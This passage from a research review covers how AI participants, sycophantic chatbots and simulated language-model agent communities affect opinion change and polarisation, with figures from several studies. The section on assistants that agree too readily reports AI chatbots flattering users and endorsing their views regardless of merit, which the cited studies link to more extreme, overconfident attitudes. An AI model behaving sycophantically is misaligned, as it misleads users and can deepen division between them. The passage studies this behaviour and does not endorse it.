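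If the effect is real, a facilitator with no opinion can still shift a group's average opinion, whereas under the variance rule that average never changes. A platform that used the same facilitator everywhere might push thousands of groups in the same direction. Comparing the level of agreement within each group before and after discussion would not reveal this.

### AI systems as members

Other experiments put one person in a discussion with several AI members. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five language-model agents, which agreed with them on one topic and disagreed on the other. The conditions used the same arguments and differed only in how many agents presented them.

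When the AI members disagreed with the person, people who faced three of them moved 0.51 points towards the AI members' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The shift with five was not significantly larger than with one, even though people reported more pressure to agree. When the AI members agreed with the person, opinions moved away from neutral by 0.25 points with one, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between three and five was significant.

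Most of the group models predict no effect of number here. Whether a person faces one opponent or five, 100% of the other members disagree, so every copying rule gives the same chance of switching. The average opinion of the others and the push in the reinforcement model are also the same. The variance rule predicts that people move further when they face more opponents, but it can't produce the more extreme opinions among people whose AI companions agreed with them. The experiment had only about 30 people in each condition and the pattern was uneven, so it gives a reason to test for an effect of number but doesn't prove one.

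Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied the mix of opinions instead. Each of 127 people talked to three language-model agents and reported their opinion repeatedly over four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the person. In another, one agent opposed them and two supported them. The last condition began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

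On factual questions, united opposition changed opinions most and fastest, while a single opponent changed them least. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This limits what we can conclude about polarisation, since many divisive issues are partly about values.

The design comes close to testing the copying rules because it compares facing one opponent out of three with facing three out of three. Proportional copying predicts that people will switch sides a third as often with one opponent as with three, and the squared rule predicts a ninth as often. Lee and Lee report standardised differences in opinion, which can't distinguish between these predictions, but the number of people who switched sides after a single round could.

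Some people became more certain of their original view. When the AI members sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. Others dismissed the AI members who supported them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. A group of identical AI moderates might therefore provoke the people it is meant to reconcile. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes the opposite tactic, in which a second AI joins the participant as a target of persuasion. Its title suggests that this may work better.

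Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied larger communities in which humans and AI members could influence each other. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds in random pairs, in which both partners described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The table shows how the similarity of the final descriptions changed as the share of AI members rose.

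| Share of AI members | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher than with humans only |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Groups with few AI members settled on human-style descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with many settled on the AI members' geometric ones. In between, humans and AI members influenced the group in different directions. People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, which contradicts the equal-weight assumption. This reluctance disappeared when AI members made up three quarters of the group.

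The percentages probably won't carry over to other settings. The lowest share was tested with only three AI members, which implies a single group. At a share of one third, agreement recovered to 0.73 when the researchers switched to a weaker AI model. The members also met in pairs and had no stake in how they described a shape. A similar experiment with opinions might still find that AI members help a community agree when they are few and hinder it when there are more of them.

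### Assistants that agree too readily

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the merits of their view. It matters most when each person consults an AI privately, because two people who disagree can then both hear that they are right.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with users had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased. One-sided facts drove the increase in extremity, and validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the persuasive arguments explanation of group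 polarisation, with a chatbot supplying the reasons instead of like-minded friends.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite overall effect in a broader experiment. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing, giving money away and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or did not, and then decided. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

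A version prompted to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, and that even a biased adviser tells them things they did not know.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found an effect only for some models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable, and none for standard models. Rathje and colleagues also chose highly polarised political issues, while most of the 30 tasks in the other study were not political. Ordinary chatbots may therefore do little to harden opinions, while chatbots designed to agree can harden them on topics where people already take sides.

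The reinforcement model would predict a much larger effect. An AI that mirrors its user exactly is at zero distance, so a user with any noticeable homophily gives it almost all their attention and is in effect influenced by their own opinion. With total influence at 20, a user at 1 would have a target of 15.2 and would eventually reach 20. The results from ordinary chatbots suggest that people don't treat repetition of their own view as independent support, or that real assistants don't repeat it closely enough.

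Private flattery could also affect human groups indirectly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, in the paper's experiments, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a personal conflict than those who had talked to one prompted to push back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect in its title. If people become quicker to leave groups after a disagreement, the adaptive models predict more division. But these studies concern feelings and intentions, so we don't yet know whether people actually leave sooner.

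These experiments all involved private conversations. In a shared discussion, an AI can't fully agree with two opponents at once, so a sycophantic one might side with the majority. In a group of five split three to two, under the squared rule, a member of the minority switches with probability 0.56 at each update and a member of the majority with probability 0.25. If an AI joins the majority, these probabilities become 0.64 and 0.16. Minority members go from just over twice as likely to switch as majority members to four times as likely, even if the AI offers no new argument.

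### Varying who is in the group

To test the group models, researchers need to vary the mix of opinions among people and compare what happens to them. The experiments above don't do this. Lee and Lee control the mix, but each group has only one human. Chen and colleagues vary the share of AI members, but in a task that doesn't involve opinions. Alsobay and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues control what members initially know, but each uses only one arrangement. The facilitation trial with charities left the mix to chance.

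Researchers could still use chance variation in how many opponents each person faced. The data from the Habermas Machine experiments are public, and about 77% of the discussions in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. In a group of five without neutral members, a person can face one to four opponents, so researchers could check whether switching rises in proportion to the opposition or faster. The assembly data would suit this comparison best, because every group discussed the same questions. If the questions differed between groups, people who were alone in their group would mostly come from questions on which their view was unusual. The unmediated groups could help to show whether the summary changes the copying rule, although those groups did not converge overall and so may contain few switches.

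An experiment could test the first illustration directly. Researchers would pair people who strongly disagree and randomly assign each pair a moderate human as a third member, a moderate AI as a third member that makes the same arguments, a written handout of those arguments, or nothing. The handout should work as well as a third member if moderates help only by supplying arguments, but less well if the variance rule is right. Comparing the human with the AI would show whether people give the two equal weight.

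## Simulated communities of language-model agents

Recruiting enough people to vary the mix of opinions in many groups is expensive, and few platforms would let researchers redesign a whole network. Simulations with language-model agents are much cheaper. Each agent is a language model prompted with an opinion and often a personal background. It reads and writes messages instead of applying a formula.

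Researchers use the agents in these simulations either as stand-ins for people or to study how AI agents influence one another. The first use requires comparing the agents with people, and the second requires models and prompts that resemble those in real use.

### How one agent responds

Language-model agents can respond to how a post is worded, whereas a numerical rule treats two posts the same if they express the same opinion. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* compared two versions of a post in favour of remote work, one polite and one that dismissed anyone who disagreed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions of agents who opposed remote work moved towards the post's position by an average of 0.23 after the polite version and 0.06 after the dismissive one.

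Language models also follow an update rule, but researchers have to measure it because no one specified it. In the same study, agents were most likely to change their opinion when the sender's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own. At the maximum distance of 2, they changed it only 8% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. This resembles a soft confidence bound, whereas the students in the experiments by Takács and colleagues moved further when they disagreed more. After a message from the opposing side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, while only 7% of the students' responses were moves away from the other person. The topics and scales differ, but a community of such agents probably starts with more repulsion than people showed in the laboratory.

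De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how agents respond to a majority. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked which one it supported. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the responses fitted one curve. If m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

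½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

β is the strength of majority-following, and h is the model's own bias, expressed as the lead in support that would have the same effect. When β = 2 and h = 0, an agent who sees 75% support for an opinion chooses it with probability 0.88, compared with 0.75 under proportional copying.

A bias of 0.2 towards yes makes an evenly divided population almost unanimous for yes. But if fewer than about 28% start with yes, majority-following outweighs the bias, and only about 6% hold yes in the end. De Marzo and colleagues observed this dependence on the starting point. With the model Gemma 3 27B, evenly divided populations always chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but populations that started with 90% for "biological sex classification" almost always stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, populations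 chose renewables whatever the starting split.

The formula also implies that majority-following agents can stay divided. With β at 2 and no bias, two equal communities with opposite majorities keep those majorities if fewer than about 19% of the agents each member sees belong to the other community. A strong bias would remove this division because it pulls both communities toward the same opinion.

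### Homophily in two models

Cau and colleagues varied homophily directly. They placed 100 agents in networks with five levels of homophily, h. At 0 agents form ties only with the opposing camp, at 0.5 they have no preference, and at 1 they form ties only with their own camp. The agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part, and all of them started at one end or the other of a seven-point scale. Each of the 100 rounds worked as follows:

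1. Every agent hears an argument from one random neighbour.
2. The agent accepts, rejects or ignores it. Accepting moves the agent one point towards the neighbour, rejecting moves it one point away, and ignoring changes nothing.
3. If the agent rejects the argument, the neighbour responds to the agent's reasons in the same way.

In a second set of runs, agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Each configuration had ten runs with each of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the levels of h at which agreement with the statement came to prevail.

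| Share who start in agreement | Llama | Llama, told neighbours' opinions | Gemma | Gemma, told neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | None | 0 to 0.5 |
| 30% | 0 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.25 | None | 0 and 0.25 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 to 0.75 | None | 0 |

Without information about their neighbours, Gemma agents hardly moved at any level of homophily, so the network made no difference. When they had that information, high homophily kept the camps apart, as most of the numerical models predict. With h at 1, Gemma and Llama agents who knew their neighbours' opinions largely stayed in their camps, although some Llama agents moved to intermediate positions. The rules leave two agents with equal opinions unchanged, so a few ties between the camps must have remained.

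The 10% minority's success at h = 0 is weak evidence that it would prevail in a well-mixed population (h = 0.5). At h = 0, the 90 majority agents can initially talk only to the ten minority agents, which makes those ten the hubs of the network. At h = 0.5, the same minority prevailed in only one of the four conditions.

The result for Llama agents given their neighbours' opinions is odd, because a minority of 10% did better than one of 30% at h = 0.5 and 0.75. Cau and colleagues generated only one network for each structure, so the ten runs don't show how much of this is due to an unusual network.

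The language models' agreeableness may explain why opinions mostly moved in one direction. Cau and colleagues put the minority on the side of agreement because earlier work had found that language models accept positive opinions more readily. Reversing the two camps' positions on the same networks would show how much that tendency contributed to the minority's success.

Repulsion is partly built into the results, because an agent that rejects an argument moves away from its neighbour by rule. A person can reject an argument without changing their opinion. The rule also makes Gemma's stability ambiguous. An agent at the end of the scale can't move further out, so constant rejection would look the same as indifference. Cau and colleagues did not test a version without this rule.

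Their prompt also describes the third option as ignoring "your original opinion", although the program treats that answer as no change. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* that such details can matter. They added one-sentence behavioural rules to agents' profiles and compared each simulation with one that lacked the rule. In a game about contributing to a common fund, rewording a rule about disliking inequality could reverse its effect on the outcome. Moving the same sentence within the profile could also change its effect. In their simulation of group polarisation, some rules increased discussion without making group opinions more extreme.

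### Recommended ties and recommended posts

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* also used 100 agents, to compare two kinds of recommender. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and its contacts read the post and updated their opinions. One recommender added 200 ties at the start to a network of about 250 ties. The other kept the ties unchanged but showed every post to four extra readers. Both chose the new contacts or extra readers either by shared contacts or by a mixture of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion.

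Without a recommender, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64, where 1 would mean half the population at each extreme. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. The increase was smallest when ties were based on shared contacts and largest when posts were chosen partly by similarity of opinion. Recommendations also made opinions more extreme, raising the average distance from neutral from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92.

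Part of the increase occurred because agents with a recommender read more posts. When the researchers stopped each simulation at the same total number of readings, the rise in variance shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The study also had no recommender that chose people at random, so it can't separate the effect of meeting similar people from that of gaining any new contacts.

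Recommending ties and recommending posts had similar effects, so in this simulation a platform would not avoid polarisation by recommending posts instead of friends. But the agents accepted every tie, read every post and remembered none of them, so a lasting tie had less chance to build trust or resentment than it would among people.

### Agents that share a model

Communities of language-model agents often run on a single model, so their members may come to agree even if they never talk. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured this by pairing each group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents reread and rewrote only their own text. The discussions lasted ten rounds, and each group had 25 agents with different occupations and evenly balanced opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country.

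| Whom each agent read | Average loss of variance |
|---|---|
| Only itself | 44% |
| About six others, mostly nearby on a ring | 70% |
| About six or seven others, mostly in its own half of the population | 82% |
| All 24 others | 86% |

Without the solo runs, a researcher would have attributed the whole loss to discussion. Even with them, the effect of network structure is uncertain. The clearest difference was between agents that read everyone and agents on the ring that read six others, but these agents also differed in how much they read. The network with two halves didn't test homophily, because Fadel and colleagues divided the population without regard to opinion.

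In 53 of 108 discussions, all the agents who still took a side ended on the same one. In the 21 that reached complete agreement, everyone settled at one end of the scale rather than compromising. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 in solo runs. The group results resemble the reinforcement model, in which a balanced population drifts to one side by chance and then reaches a radical consensus. The language model that scored the texts tended to assign more extreme labels than a human reader did, but it also scored the solo runs, so this tendency is unlikely to explain the difference between them and the groups.

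Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their disagreements. The most effective hid names, merged near-identical arguments and accepted a change of opinion only if the agent made the same change when the two sides' arguments were presented in the opposite order. It preserved more variance in opinion in 84 of 108 discussions, but mostly it just delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

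An agent's bias when alone may not predict even the direction a community moves. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had pairs of agents choose between two words and awarded points if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. For many word pairs, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B slightly or strongly preferred one word before any meeting, and interaction could amplify or overturn that preference. Alone, they favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With GPT-4o, individual agents started out neutral between "African" and "White", but the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as population size increased.

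"Group size" in that study means the size of the population, since agents always met in pairs. The results therefore don't show whether larger discussion groups favour agreement, but they suggest that a simulation of 100 agents can be a poor guide to a community of thousands. Some populations became fully predictable with only two agents, while others still depended on chance with about 10,000. For large populations, Flint and colleagues used response probabilities they had measured from the models in advance. Their agents also earned points for matching, whereas people in a political argument often have reasons not to agree.

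### Comparisons with human groups

Of these simulations of opinion and convention, only the one by Fadel and colleagues has agents respond to arguments from several others at once. Agents in the study by De Marzo and colleagues respond to the whole group's opinions without discussing them. None of these studies compared its results with human groups under the same conditions, but three others did.

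For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from 697 groups of four Americans on 107 topics. Each person wrote short public posts and chatted with the other three in turn, so this study also tests pairwise influence. The researchers then gave each participant's background, opinion and reasons to an agent and replayed the discussion. In the test groups, the standard deviation of private opinions on a six-point scale fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents moved towards their partners more readily than people did. Training the model on other groups' conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than among people.

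In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to simulate 100 real group chats in which people had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Each agent began with one participant's answer. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the matching agent groups using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% using the same model in reasoning mode.

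Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement across all 100 groups then fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. Most of the agreement in chat mode therefore depended on interaction, while agents in reasoning mode mostly reached the same answer separately. Agreement did not mean they were right, since 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer when ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern" replaced the letters and numbers on the cards.

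Simulations may instead understate agreement when a question has no correct answer. In a test with 20 students in five groups, who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but this result and Gemma's unchanging opinions are reasons not to assume that simulations always exaggerate agreement.

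*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated and human group chats. It simulated foreign-policy experiments on 771 human groups, some made up of equals and others with a leader who made the final decision. The experiments tested, for instance, whether groups take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost. Agents running on GPT-4o reproduced the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons, but on two of the three tasks, agents' final answers within a group were closer together than people's.

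A simulation can therefore correctly predict which way a group's decision will shift but be wrong about how much its members disagree, which is what matters for polarisation. None of the three comparisons tested how the mix of opinions in a group changes the outcome, or let members leave for groups they preferred, so the effects of homophily in simulated communities have not been checked against human groups.
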